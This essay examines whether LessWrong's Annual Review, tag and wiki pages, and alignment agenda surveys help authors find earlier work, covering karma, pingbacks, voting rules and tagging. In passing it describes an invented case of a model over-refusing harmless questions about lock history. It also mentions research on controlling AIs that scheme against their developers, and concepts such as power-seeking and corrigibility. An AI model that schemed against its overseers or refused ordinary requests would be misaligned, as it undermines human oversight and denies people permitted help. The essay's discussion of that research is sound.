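# LessWrong annual reviews, tag pages and agenda surveys as tools for finding prior alignment work

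## What related work does and which three tools are in question

The related work section of a research paper identifies the closest earlier results and explains how the new work differs from them. Academic journals and conferences expect one. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of its research appears as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where no editor asks for a related work section and many authors leave it out. The community around these forums has built three tools that could fill this gap: LessWrong's Annual Review, in which members reassess old posts; tag and wiki pages, which sort posts by subject; and surveys of alignment agendas, which record who is working on what. It is unclear whether these tools help authors find and build on earlier work or mainly mark popular posts as the ones to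 know.

### What the section is for

To write a related-work section, an author has to find the result closest to her own, read it, and state what her own work adds. If it adds nothing, she can drop the project, and if she searched early enough, she has saved herself the work. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* describes a paper's contribution as one to three specific novel claims added to a body of knowledge. Readers need a description of that body of knowledge to check whether the claims are novel, and they look for it in the related-work section.

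A related work section also credits earlier authors. According to *How (and how not) to present related work*, readers and reviewers take the section as a sign of how innovative, credible and thorough a study is, and an author who treats it lightly may miss earlier work that would have supported her own theory, methods or conclusions. The essay also warns against a laundry list of earlier work (A did X, B did Y), often in date order. Such a list does little more than give credit, because it doesn't explain how the earlier results bear on the new one.

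Leaving out a related work section can hide a new finding, as in this invented example. A researcher trains a small language model to refuse questions about picking locks, and finds that it now also refuses questions about the history of locks. She writes this up as a forum post that doesn't mention earlier work. Two years before, someone else had posted the same effect in a smaller model and had fixed it by mixing harmless questions about locks into the training data. She mixed in such questions too, but her model kept refusing. She has therefore found that a known remedy failed on a larger model, but she doesn't report this because she didn't know the remedy existed. Her readers learn something that was already known, the earlier author gets no credit, and a third researcher who starts from the older post finds no link to the newer one.

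*Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* recalls that LessWrong research posts in 2022 had short related-work sections or none. Neel Nanda's post on reverse engineering a small model that does modular arithmetic had none. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions (roughly, the idea that very different minds would settle on the same concepts) cited physics and statistics, but not the machine-learning research on similar questions. The author had pushed for related-work sections, believing that many people on LessWrong were redoing academic work or would have benefited a lot from knowing the literature. This is one person's recollection, and as the title indicates, the author has partly changed their mind. Still, the Wentworth example shows a limit of the tools. The work he left out was academic machine learning, so even a complete index of forum posts could have led him to it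 only through another post that cited it.

### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about human reasoning on the group blog Overcoming Bias in 2006 and moved to a new community site, LessWrong, in 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and his essays drew readers interested in both reasoning and AI safety. LessWrong is a nonprofit funded by donations and welcomes posts on almost any topic.

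The Alignment Forum dates from 2018. The LessWrong team built it and runs it on the same code and database as LessWrong. According to its *Welcome and FAQ*, the forum automatically copies every new post and comment to LessWrong, and the two sites share user accounts.

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum differ in membership. In 2021 the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put the number of members at about 50 to 100. Members could post without review and promote other people's posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become one. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and hope the post was promoted, or submit a piece to the forum and wait a few days for a decision. In a discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, one of the forum's administrators wrote that the team is very unlikely to accept an application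 and prefers to invite people.

The team argued that journals or conferences might have been the best way to publish research in the past, but that a well-designed forum offers immediate publication, easy linking and a "distributed rating of quality", which it likened to peer review. The AI Alignment Forum was to become "the archive and library of the field". The team did not address a referee's power to send a manuscript back for ignoring the closest earlier result. A forum reader who votes on posts lacks that power and can only comment after publication, if she happens to know the earlier result and has the time.

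### Karma and pingbacks

Karma is the running total of reader votes on a post or a user. LessWrong asks its readers to vote up what they want to see more of, which may not be new or correct. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which the reader casts by holding the button down, counts for 1 point from a new account, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. A user's strong vote power also counts in the Annual Review. Since a user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything she has written, people whose past posts were popular have more say over which posts rise next. LessWrong defends this as a way to give trusted members more influence than newcomers. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate tally, shown next to an omega sign, which only people with voting rights on that forum can change.

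A pingback is a link to a post from another page on LessWrong, and is the forum's nearest equivalent of a citation. The LessWrong team launched pingbacks in November 2019 as an opt-in experiment (*LW Team Updates November 2019*, 2019). One early user reported on LessWrong opening a random post to check that pingbacks worked and immediately finding an interesting post from earlier in the year.

Karma and pingback counts can rank posts differently. In December 2023 Raemon, who has run several of the Annual Reviews, queried the site's database for the most linked posts of 2022, hoping to find "hidden gems". The results, in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, include the third part of a series on brain-like AI, with 79 karma and 36 pingbacks, and "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", with 647 karma and 16 pingbacks. The parts of a long series probably link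 to one another, though, and a link count does not show whether the people linking to a post agreed with it. Nanda's post on modular arithmetic, the one without related work, had 48 pingbacks, so leaving out its predecessors evidently did not stop later authors from citing it. It was seventh on Raemon's list, which ranked posts by the combined karma of the pages that linked to them.

### The three tools

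The Annual Review is LessWrong's yearly process of nominating, reviewing and voting on posts at least a year old. LessWrong calls it "kind of like our site's peer review process". Members wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and later nominated 671 of them. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* announced 50 for Best of LessWrong, the permanent page of each year's top posts.

A tag is a subject label that users attach to posts. Each tag has a page that lists its posts, ordered by users' votes on how well the tag fits each one. The page can also include an editable wiki article that explains the concept.

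An agenda survey is a post or site that lists current alignment research programmes with their aims, people and outputs. Its compilers cover about a year of publications at a time, including both academic papers and forum posts.

### Five tests

Five things determine how far any of these tools can replace a related-work section, and a tool may do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage is whether the tool lists the work at all. The 50 winning posts of 2024 are about 1% of that year's posts and cover subjects from AI to personal productivity, so for most narrow questions the winners' page will not include the nearest earlier result. A tag page can list any number of posts, but only work that someone has posted on the site.

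Recall is the share of the relevant earlier works that a search finds. Suppose ten earlier works bear on the lock-picking result. If a tool lists six of them and the researcher's search finds three, the tool's coverage is 60 per cent and her recall is 30 per cent. Recall can never exceed coverage. How far it falls short depends on the labels, the order of the results, how long she keeps reading and her vocabulary. If other people file the effect under "over-refusal" and she has never met the word, she may miss a page that lists many relevant works. Both coverage and recall are hard to measure because nobody has the complete list of relevant works. An estimate of recall needs a reference list from another source and is only as good as that list.

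Currency is whether the entry is up to date. The Alignment Forum's introduction for newcomers recommended four series of posts. One reader who found it in late 2021 commented that they took the advice seriously and at first didn't know of anything else important to read. A later commenter on the AI Alignment Forum page complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. An old list can do more harm than no list, because a newcomer can't see what is missing from it.

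Evaluation means that the tool records whether the work held up. The lock-picking researcher needs to know both that an earlier remedy exists and whether anyone has since found it inadequate. Karma is a poor guide to this, because readers cast many of their votes while a post is new. The LessWrong team says it runs the Annual Review partly because flaws take time to surface and initial hype takes time to fade. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the post that opened the 2024 Review, makes the same case more bluntly and adds that later review matters most for posts whose ideas have spread widely.

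The last test, use, is whether authors consult the tool when they write, and it is the hardest to settle. The anecdote about pingbacks comes from someone who was trying out a new feature and wasn't looking for anything in particular. Better evidence would be a post whose author cites an earlier result they found through a tag page, a survey or the list of review winners, but authors seldom mention how they found what they cite.

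### Two answers

One view is that the tools are imperfect but do help authors find prior work, so a researcher who spends an hour with them will know more about her predecessors than one who does not. The rival view is that they mainly canonize certain posts, marking them as ones that members are expected to know and cite. If so, an author who relies on the tools will cite the same well-known posts as everyone else and still miss the obscure one that anticipated her work.

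LessWrong's team is open about its interest in a canon. Moderators pick out series of posts that they think belong in the site's "intellectual canon", and the team counts a large stock of shared background ideas among the things that set the forum apart. This is reasonable, because people who have read the same twenty posts can argue without starting from the beginning each time. But it conflicts with the hope of being a library, because a canon leaves out posts so that everyone reads the same few, while a library is useful because it keeps the item that one person a year asks for.

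Both views could be partly true, most simply because the three tools differ. A vote that reduces thousands of posts to 50 is bound to canonize to some degree, whatever the voters intend, while a tag page that lists everything on a subject does so much less. The reader's purpose matters too. A list of winners serves someone new to alignment well, because she wants the handful of posts that others will assume she has read. An author who already has a result wants the most similar earlier work, which may have had eleven votes and no review, and so may be missing from that list.

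Pingback counts are also hard to interpret because more people see a post once it appears on the Best of LessWrong page, and presumably more people link to it. A high count some years later could mean that voters recognised a useful post, or that the page made the post better known. Counts from before the vote are therefore better evidence than later ones.

If the Review mainly canonizes posts, its winners should mostly be posts that already had high karma, and an author who uses the tools to research a narrow question should find only famous posts or nothing. If the tools instead help authors find prior work, the same author should find at least some little-known posts that bear directly on her question, and such posts should appear in authors' citations.

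## The case for judging posts a year after publication

LessWrong's team started the Annual Review because it thought karma and comments reward the wrong posts. Raemon made the argument in November 2019 in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, the post that opened the first round. Authors could then hope for comments, votes and links from other writers, but he wrote that comments and votes nudge people towards clickbait and controversy. Rigorous posts tend to draw few comments because they leave readers less to criticise, and because finding a fault in them or building on them takes more knowledge of the subject.

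Also, once a post leaves the front page, few people see it and its author has little reason to return to it. Raemon had in mind the post that has become the best reference on its subject after two years but still opens with a warning that the author is only thinking out loud. He wanted authors to clean up such posts for later readers.

Raemon proposed waiting a year before judging posts. A new post feels exciting, but after a year readers can ask whether they have actually used the idea. He was unsure about much of the design, including whether to rely on the whole community or on a few trusted judges, and his colleagues disagreed about what sort of evaluation would be useful. He was most confident that reviewers should look at older posts.

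He borrowed an analogy with physics from a strategy document by Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team. Physicists publish new ideas in journals, the important and true ones end up in textbooks, and students learn from the textbooks before writing papers that build on them. LessWrong had something like the journals but no equivalent of the textbooks. However, a physicist checking whether somebody has already published her finding searches the journals.

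A second argument came six years later, from a team member who counts himself among the Review's sceptics. In *Are we full of bullshit?* he wrote that mathematicians have proofs and many physicists have clean experiments, while most questions on LessWrong allow neither. Machine-learning experiments are easy to repeat, but he thought it unclear how much they show about the questions that motivate them, such as whether AI will kill everyone. People in such a field have to go back and recheck the ideas that excited them. His argument shows that the field needs a check, but a vote by the same readers a year later may be a weak one. One commenter objected that the Review looks for the best posts and doesn't try to find popular ones that turned out false. Another replied that anyone can find these by listing the highly upvoted posts and crossing off the winners. That only partly works, because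 some posts miss the winners' list when nobody takes the time to review them.

### Goals, and questions for reviewers

Raemon wanted the first Review to improve authors' long-term incentives, feedback and rewards, and to produce a "Best of 2018" collection for people who don't follow the site daily. The third goal was to create common knowledge of what the community thinks about disputed posts, meaning that members would know one another's views and know that others knew them too. Ordinary karma scores obscure these views because some readers vote for posts they believe and others for hypotheses they find exciting, and only a vocal minority express their disagreement in comments.

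Helping authors find earlier work was not one of the review's goals, but the questions Raemon asked reviewers are relevant to it. He asked them how a post had been useful, where it fits in "the broader intellectual landscape", whether its claims hold up, how it could be improved, and which follow-up projects they hoped to see.

Answering the question about the landscape is much like writing a related-work section. The author can cite only what existed when she published, but a reviewer a year later can also name the replies, failed replications and better versions that followed. For someone about to start a project, those later works may matter more than what came before the post.

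Five years later, Raemon described the purpose differently. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, published in December 2024, he wrote that the list of winners gives the review its stakes, but that he is most excited by a side effect, which is that members spend two months thinking together about how ideas fit. Nobody has measured this benefit. He also admitted that he wonders every November whether the review is worth it, but said he finds it rewarding once he starts reviewing.

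### From nomination to final vote

The process has three phases and takes about two months. The team used the same rules for the posts of 2023 and 2024.

Nominations last two weeks. Members nominate a post by casting a preliminary vote for it, and it needs two positive votes to advance. Voters need an account created before the year under review. The nominations page shows voters the posts they have read, voted on or commented on, which saves time but steers them towards what they already know. In the first Review, only members with 1,000 karma could nominate, and they had to explain how a post had been useful to them over the long term.

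Since the 2023 round, members have also been able to nominate work from outside the site. A member pastes in a web address, the software imports the page or PDF, and the member writes a short review explaining its relevance. Raemon wanted LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to orient to "the entire literature" on AI risk, including work that never appeared as a blog post. This could help with gaps like the one in Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, where the missing predecessors were academic papers, but only if a member knows the paper and imports it.

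Four weeks of discussion follow, in which anyone may write a review. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote. Raemon told reviewers that calling a post great or overrated gives voters little information. Reviewers help more by saying that they often link people to the post, and even more by saying how many people they sent it to and what it helped them understand.

The review requirement removes a lot of posts. For 2022, 363 posts had the two votes they needed, and 168 of them received a review, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. The other 195 dropped out, presumably in most cases because nobody got round to reviewing them. When the 2024 round opened, a commenter pointed out that critical reviews also meet the requirement, so a reader who explains why an unreviewed post is undeserving helps it into the final vote. The commenter suggested letting reviewers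 flag a review as critical so that it would not count. Another commenter asked why a post with no review from the discussion phase was still eligible for the final vote, so the software may not have applied the rule strictly.

The final vote takes two weeks. The voting page shows voters the reviews, which they have to skim before settling their votes. The team treats the result as a strong guide to the winners' list but keeps some room for editorial judgement.

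### What a vote costs

Members vote by giving each post a strength, which may be negative, and paying for it from a budget of 500 points. The system is a form of quadratic voting, in which each extra unit of support for the same post costs more than the last. The first unit costs 1 point, the second 2, the third 3. A vote of strength *n* therefore costs

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points.

Raemon suggests a vote of strength 1 for a good post, 4 for a quite important one and 9 for a crucial piece of intellectual progress. Under the formula, these votes use 1 point, 4 × 5/2 = 10 points and 9 × 10/2 = 45 points, which match the figures he gives. A voter with 500 points can cast eleven votes of strength 9, fifty of strength 4 or five hundred of strength 1, for a total strength of 99, 200 or 500 respectively. If she uses more than 500 points, the software scales all her votes down.

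The Review's voting rules could help little-known work. Under one vote per person, a technical post that three specialists consider crucial loses to a pleasant essay that twenty people liked. In the Review, the specialists can each give the post 9, for a total of 27, while the essay's readers reach only 20 if each gives it 1. The specialists spend 135 points between them and the essay's readers spend 20. But the post wins only if all three specialists vote and somebody has written a review of it.

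Voters in the first Review also noticed a loophole in the arithmetic. Suppose there are fifty posts and a member gives nine of them a strength of 10, at 55 points each, for 495 points. If she lowers every vote by one, the nine posts get 9 each, for 405 points, and the other forty-one get −1 each, for 41 points. The gaps between the posts stay the same, and she uses 49 fewer points. One voter admitted to doing this. The saving is small, but it means that scattered −1 votes on a post may come from members saving points rather than from criticism.

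The team then weights the votes. In earlier rounds, votes from members with 1,000 karma counted three times as much as everyone else's. Raemon disliked the sudden jump at 1,000, and from the 2023 round the software has multiplied each vote by the member's strong vote power. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* puts the multiplier at around 6 for members who have been active for a fairly short time, 8 or 9 for most long-standing members and 14 for a few. Each step up in vote power takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before.

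The review multiplies each vote by the voter's strong vote power. A newcomer with a power of 1 who uses 45 points on a vote of strength 9 adds 9 to a post's total. A long-standing member with a power of 9 adds the same amount with a vote of strength 1, which needs only one point. Raemon conceded that karma is "a pretty messy indicator" of good judgement, and critics see the weighting as another advantage for insiders. The team publishes the votes without their weights to protect anonymity, so outsiders cannot recompute the ranking.

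After the first vote, Ben Pace, another member of the team, wrote in *2018 Review* (2020) that the median post had votes from 17 people, and that two or three moderately strong votes could move a post about ten places. He thought the ranking was reliable to within about ten places and advised against agonising over whether a post came 42nd or 43rd. Far more people vote now, which should reduce the noise, but the page of winners lists only the top 50, so a difference of a few places near the cutoff can decide whether a post appears there.

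### Who takes part

The counts below come from the team's yearly results posts, including *2019 Review* (2021). For 2023 and 2024, the "final vote" column counts only reviewed posts that ended with a positive total.

| Posts from | Written | Nominated | In the final vote | Reviewers | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,703 | – | 75 | 39 | 59 |
| 2019 | – | – | 116 | – | 88 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | – | – |
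| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 100 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 94 | 363 |

The number of voters has grown about sixfold since the first Review, partly because the rules changed. For the posts of 2018, only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote, and 59 of the 430 who qualified did so, or about 14%. A year later the team let members with less karma vote. Of the 88 people who voted, 61 met the old threshold, so turnout among established members had barely changed. Many voters also vote on fewer posts than asked. Raemon asked people to vote on at least six, and 161 of the 408 voters did so for the posts of 2023, as did 135 of the 363 for 2024.

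The number of reviewers has grown more slowly than the number of voters, from 39 to about a hundred. Those 39 wrote 120 reviews of the 75 posts from 2018, or 1.6 per post. For 2022, the 168 posts in the final vote received 227 reviews, or about 1.4 per post. A typical post that reaches the vote therefore has one or two written reviews. This is comparable to many journals, where two referees are common, but journal editors choose referees for their knowledge of the subject, while the Review's reviewers volunteer.

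The share of posts that get this far has stayed between 3% and 5%, and was about 4% in 2024. For the rest, the Review adds nothing to what a reader could learn from karma and the original comments. Habryka was encouraged to see little correlation between posts' vote totals and their karma in both of the first two years. He regarded this as a test of whether the Review was worth the effort, since the team would learn almost nothing new from a ranking that merely repeated the karma scores.

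### From books to a web page

At first the main product was a printed book. Raemon liked print partly because a book is hard to edit afterwards, which gives authors a reason to tidy their posts first. The team also offered $2,000 in prizes for authors of the top posts and up to $2,000 for reviewers. In the first round, many authors updated their posts with new thinking or clearer explanations. In December 2020, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) published a rewrite of his post on why seeking power is often useful to an agent whatever its goal.

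*A Map that Reflects the Territory* collected posts from 2018 and became available for preorder in December 2020. *The Engines of Cognition* followed a year later with posts from 2019, and *The Carving of Reality*, with posts from 2020, came out in August 2023. LessWrong's index of the Reviews lists no book for later years. When the third volume came out, its newest posts were more than two and a half years old, which is a long time in AI research. Readers also cannot follow links from a printed page to the work it mentions.

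In February 2024 the team replaced the books with a page showing the top 50 posts from each Review so far, sorted into categories and illustrated with specially made art. Some readers complained that they had only titles, authors and pictures to go by, and the team later added short summaries. The team also made reviews more visible. Raemon thought people had little incentive to write thoughtful reviews, because a review attracted some attention when it was new and then got lost among the comments. Since the 2023 round, any review with at least 10 karma appears beside the post on Best of LessWrong, and also when the home page features the post. Later readers can therefore see objections from critics who disagree with the voters.

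The winners sometimes include agenda surveys, which can lead a reader to many more works than the winners' page lists. A review of the alignment literature was among the ten highest-ranked AI posts of 2018, and "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety" ranked 46th for 2023. A similar overview of who was doing what in technical alignment ranked 56th for 2022 and was not listed on the page.

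Every Review since the first has opened in the first week of December. If the team keeps to that schedule, the Review of posts from 2025 will open in December 2026.

### What a good review adds

The top post of 2023 was a paper, "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", about getting useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to do harm. One of its authors later reviewed it. He wrote that the paper had led to further research by his own group and others, and had helped make control one of the main strategies people discuss for handling AIs that scheme against their developers. He also found it hard to separate the paper's influence from that of a follow-up post arguing for the same approach. Someone who starts from the paper can learn from this review that the follow-up post and later research exist. The reviewer was praising his own paper, and readers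 should allow for that.

She also gets the opposing view in "The Case Against AI Control Research", John Wentworth's review of the same paper. Raemon did not fully agree with the review, but said it had changed his thinking more directly than any other. He valued how Wentworth separated the danger of scheming at different stages of AI development and asked what else has to go right at each stage. Wentworth's objection now appears beside the paper on Best of LessWrong. The paper's own related-work section could not have included it, because he had not yet written it.

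Other reviews record a change of mind. "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" ranked 26th in the review of 2023 posts. Its author later wrote that he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily name, and representation engineering, which reads or steers a model through that activity. He still saw big problems with sparse autoencoders, and he stood by the post's advice about priorities. People who cite the post without reading the review may not know that he has partly given up its case against interpretability.

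Some of the most useful discussion has come too late to affect the vote. "Thoughts on Human Models", a 2019 post, argues that AI developers should consider building systems that do not model people. It did poorly in the vote. In a comment under the results, a colleague of one of its authors called it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts on AI safety of the previous five years. That author then gave what he thought was a clearer reason for the proposal than the post had given. He wrote that it is very hard to separate safe reasoning about humans from dangerous reasoning about humans, but that it may be easier to notice when a system that should be thinking only about transistors has started to think about people. Another researcher answered the post's arguments one at a time, then discussed with the author whether the proposal conflicts with iterated amplification, an earlier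 proposal in which a person works with copies of a model to produce the answers that train its successor.

Like a related-work section, that exchange compared the post with its nearest rival to find where they differed. It happened after voting had closed. The colleague said he had been short of time during the Review and had felt it would be uncouth to post a review that only said the post deserved votes. He now thought he had been wrong to hold back, since even a short note might have started a larger conversation and led other people to write better reviews.

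## The case for sorting posts by tag and wiki page

The Review reassesses in writing about 4% of a year's posts, and the earlier result an author needs is often in one of the others. The LessWrong team built tags so that people could find those posts too. Ruby, the team member who ran the project, explained why in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* in July 2020. He described intellectual progress as a conversation that thinkers carry on over decades, which they can do only if later thinkers can find what earlier ones said.

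Like Raemon, Ruby was concerned about posts that had left the front page. His example was anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything. The site had collected 81 posts on the subject in 11 years but none in the previous four months, so a newcomer would have seen no sign of them. Ruby compared tags to the Royal Society, whose meetings and journal gave European scientists a way to communicate with one another. More than half of the scientists who made major discoveries in the 150 years after its founding were members. He admitted that this doesn't prove the Society helped. It presumably also elected people because of discoveries they had already made.

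Two days later Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a more practical case in *PSA: Tagging is Awesome* (2020). He wrote that tags explain the site's jargon, and that people who tag posts on their favourite subject usually discover that others have written more about it than they knew. He advised anyone creating a tag to search the site for the term and tag every relevant result. A tag page made this way records the results of that search, so the next author doesn't have to repeat it.

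This helps most when the first searcher knew the subject well. Demski had been tagging topics that few posts discuss and few people remember, and he pointed out that only someone familiar with such a topic can recognise the posts that belong to it. He considered this the main benefit of tagging. Tagging could help the lock-picking researcher, who had never met the word "over-refusal". If she finds one post on the effect, she can follow its tag to the others, whatever words their authors used.

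### How a post gets a tag

The LessWrong team created the site's first tag in March 2020 to let readers filter posts about coronavirus, which by then made up half of all new posts. In July the team opened tag creation to all users, and it still reviews new tags and merges or deletes poor ones.

As a rule of thumb, a tag should have at least three good posts, preferably by two or more authors. The team asks tag creators to choose the name most people would search for, such as "Emotions" rather than "Affect", and to put other likely search terms in the description so that the site's search finds the page under those too. A good description starts by defining the concept and links to related tags. It can also recommend introductions and list work published elsewhere.

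Users vote for or against a tag's relevance to a post, and the post carries the tag as long as the votes add up to more than zero. These votes have the same strengths as votes on posts, so users with more karma have more say.

The team's guidance is that tag pages should be curated lists, so taggers can leave out posts that mention a subject only in passing and low-quality posts that discuss it. This suits a reader who wants an introduction, but an author checking whether a result is new would rather see the low-quality posts too, because one of them could contain her result.

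### Relevance and karma

Tag pages sort posts by relevance score by default. Suppose the tag "Over-refusal" has two posts. One is a popular essay about a new chatbot, with a single paragraph on needless refusals. The other describes a fix for over-refusal in a small model, and hardly anyone read it.

| Post | Karma | Relevance votes | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on a new chatbot | 300 | +1, +2, −2 | 1 |
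| Fix for over-refusal | 11 | +6, +2 | 8 |

The essay's author has little karma and applied the tag with an ordinary vote, worth 1 point. One established member agreed and another disagreed, each with a vote worth 2. A specialist with 1,000 karma gave the fix a strong vote, worth 6, and a colleague added 2. The fix therefore comes first on the tag page, although a ranking by karma would put it far below the essay. One more vote of −2 would remove the essay from the page.

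A single vote can also matter a lot in this example. Without the specialist, the fix would have had a score of 2, and one more supporter of the essay could have reversed the order. A prolific tagger commented under the open call that one person can create a tag, describe it and find its posts, but it takes several people's votes to put the posts in a sensible order. He thought too few people were voting, and the crowded tags, such as the one for AI risk, needed votes most.

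Raemon had suggested a scheme that would need fewer voters. Each voter would choose a level of relevance, such as "high" or "top", and the median choice would set the post's place. The same tagger saw problems with it. A troll could put a tag on many unrelated posts and rate them all "top", with no other votes to balance his. Karma would also decide the order within a level, so someone who preferred a 50-karma post to a 150-karma one might dishonestly give the 150-karma post a lower rating. The team wavered on whether the change would be worth the programming time.

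LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page, which collects posts about these features, shows both the strength and the weakness of relevance voting. In April 2025 it listed 30 posts. A notice with 31 karma came fourth, and the post with the most karma, 93, came nineteenth. The page also listed a 2012 proposal for a scholarly wiki on AI risk, with 28 karma, which anyone planning such a wiki today would want to read. But the 93-karma post, from 2021, is about making the wiki and tag features easier to discover, so it is more than marginally relevant. The first fifteen posts all date from 2019 or 2020, when the team was building the system and many users were voting. Later posts have probably ranked lower mainly because fewer people voted on them.

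### Tagging the archive

In July 2020 the team asked users to tag every post with more than 25 karma, 4,735 posts in all, and put a progress bar on the front page. *Tagging Progress at 100%* (2020) announced on 22 August that the tagging was finished. The most active taggers received the printed set of winning posts from the first Review.

Some posts could remain hard to find even when the progress bar was full, because the threshold excluded posts with little karma, such as the 11-karma fix in the example. The threshold also disadvantaged old posts. An upvote had once counted for 1 point, but by 2020 the average vote was worth 3 or 4, and the team had not recalculated the old totals. A good post from 2010 could miss the threshold while a mediocre one from 2020 passed it. One organiser called the threshold of 25 an awkward compromise and would have preferred about 50 for recent posts.

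A post also needed only one tag to count. Late in the campaign the organiser realised it was fairly easy to give each remaining post one of the six core tags, which are broad labels such as "AI" and "Rationality". Most posts ended up with several tags, but a post tagged only "AI" is hardly easier to find than an untagged one. Core tags are more useful for filtering. In January 2023, after a rise in posts about AI, *LW Filter Tags* announced that the front page would treat posts on rationality and world modelling as if they had 10 more karma, unless readers had chosen their own settings.

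The team graded the tag pages too, as A-Class, B-Class, C-Class, Stub or Flagged. Every page started as a Stub, and only moderators could change its grade. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* (2020), a user suggested that the grades worked as a "neglected-o-meter", measuring how far a page fell short of what its subject deserved, and a team member agreed. "Effective Altruism" got an A after one user rewrote it, but the team member wanted to withhold an A from "Heuristics and Biases", a central subject on the site, until the page needed no more work. The grades helped volunteers decide where to spend their time, but a reader couldn't conclude from an A that the page listed every relevant post.

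### Articles from two older sites

LessWrong had run a separate wiki since 2009. In September 2020 the team began moving it into the tag system, so that a page could both explain a concept and list the posts about it. The team imported 573 of the roughly 600 wiki pages, with 266,000 words in all. Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* divides the imported pages into 76 that became new tags, 111 merged with existing tags, and 386 "wiki-only" pages, to which users cannot attach posts.

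Ruby made many pages wiki-only because he didn't want three to five nearly identical tags to come up whenever somebody tagged a post. He preferred one tag for each cluster of ideas, with links to the narrower articles. This makes tagging easier but searching harder for an author with a narrow question. "Utility indifference", an early idea for building an AI that doesn't mind people changing its goals, was imported as a wiki-only page, so a reader would have found an article but no list of posts. Moderators can turn a wiki-only page into a tag by changing one checkbox. *Latest & Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* (2020) announced in November that the import was complete and reported that it had taken dozens of hours of manual cleanup.

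The second import, in February 2025, came from Arbital, a site its founders had hoped would succeed Wikipedia. It closed to new development in 2017. Yudkowsky had written roughly 250,000 words there, mostly on alignment. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) recommends, among others, his articles on corrigibility (whether an AI lets people correct it) and on goals useful to almost any agent. Many alignment posts rely on these concepts, and an author who wants to credit their origin can now find the articles on the same site as the posts.

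Arbital introduced "lenses", alternative versions of a page that readers can switch between. On an ordinary wiki, a specialist who rewrites a page often has to argue with the previous author, who wants the old text back. Lenses keep both versions and show the one with more likes first. In *Multiuser Wiki*, Gwern similarly proposes letting each user write a personal entry beneath the shared one and criticise it there. A researcher could use a lens to compare an old concept with recent papers without changing the original text.

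That would be useful for the Arbital pages, because the team holds edits to the best of them to a higher standard, especially pages written in a single author's voice. This protects good writing but can also preserve outdated terms. One of the recommended articles is titled "Context disaster". According to the announcement, the problem is now called misgeneralization, which is when a model behaves well in training and badly in new circumstances. A search for "misgeneralization" will find the page only if somebody has added the word to it.

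Likes also determine the order of the Concepts page, the site's index of tags and articles. Each like counts as much as the user's strong vote. Soon after the import, one user complained that "Rationality Quotes", with 136 posts, was hard to reach because nobody had liked it. A team member replied that much of the ranking came from a single pass he and Ben Pace made through the list, and that anyone who disagreed could add a like. He didn't think a page should rank highly just because it had many posts. That is a reasonable way to choose what newcomers see, but it means the index, like the Review, reflects what some members consider important.

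### Overlapping and drifting tags

When two tags cover nearly the same subject, posts get split between them, and an author who finds one tag may not think to check the other. In 2020 a user asked when to use "AI" and when to use "AI Risk", having noticed that only some technical safety posts had the "AI Risk" tag. The answer was that all technical safety posts should have "AI", but only those explicitly about risk should have "AI Risk". A technical post whose author doesn't mention risk can therefore be missing from the "AI Risk" page, even if it is highly relevant.

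Another dispute concerned logical uncertainty, uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. The site had a tag only for logical induction, one method for handling it. A user created the broader tag and added it to every post under the narrower one, then found he couldn't remove the narrower tag from posts where it didn't belong, because other people had voted for it. He also doubted that a search for "logical uncertainty" would turn up all the important posts.

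Narrow tags tend to become broader as people use them. A team member saw users apply "Biology" to anything that mentioned a living thing, including posts of no interest to biologists. The usual remedies are an explicit name and a description that mentions the neighbouring tag. The team member also pointed out that stray posts do little harm if voters keep the best posts at the top. But he leaned towards broad tags by default, because somebody has to maintain fine distinctions. A broad page is more likely to list the nearest earlier result, but an author has to read further to find it.

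Posts with a narrow tag do not automatically get the broader one. One user found that "That Alien Message", a story he considered part of the AI safety canon, had the tag for keeping an AI in a box but was missing from the alignment page. Habryka advised using both tags. He was reluctant to build a strict hierarchy because most subjects fit inside one another only approximately.

### The work of maintaining the pages

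When someone asked whether tagging needed specialists, a team member answered that nearly all working wikis depend on a small group of dedicated editors. When tagging is left to casual users, they create duplicate tags under different names and don't add new tags to old posts. LessWrong has long had trouble recruiting a group of dedicated editors. In 2009, a commenter on *wiki.lesswrong.com is live*, the post announcing the old wiki, asked how to give people more reason to contribute. In 2020 the team conceded that it had no good way to reward taggers and that the system would depend on their continued effort. It later let readers vote on individual edits, but said this "didn't quite work out".

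Without enough upkeep, tags can be left empty, as happened on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement that uses the same tagging software. *Reworking the Tagging System* counted 46 tags with no posts, almost a quarter of the total, and proposed that anyone who creates a tag should apply it to at least one post.

Still, volunteers can improve a poor page quickly. One user created a "Category Theory" tag while admitting that he knew very little about the subject. Another found the description uninformative and dismissive, and wrote a better one. The team encourages people to post a rough description and let others correct it. This works when a knowledgeable reader comes by, which is less likely for an obscure subject.

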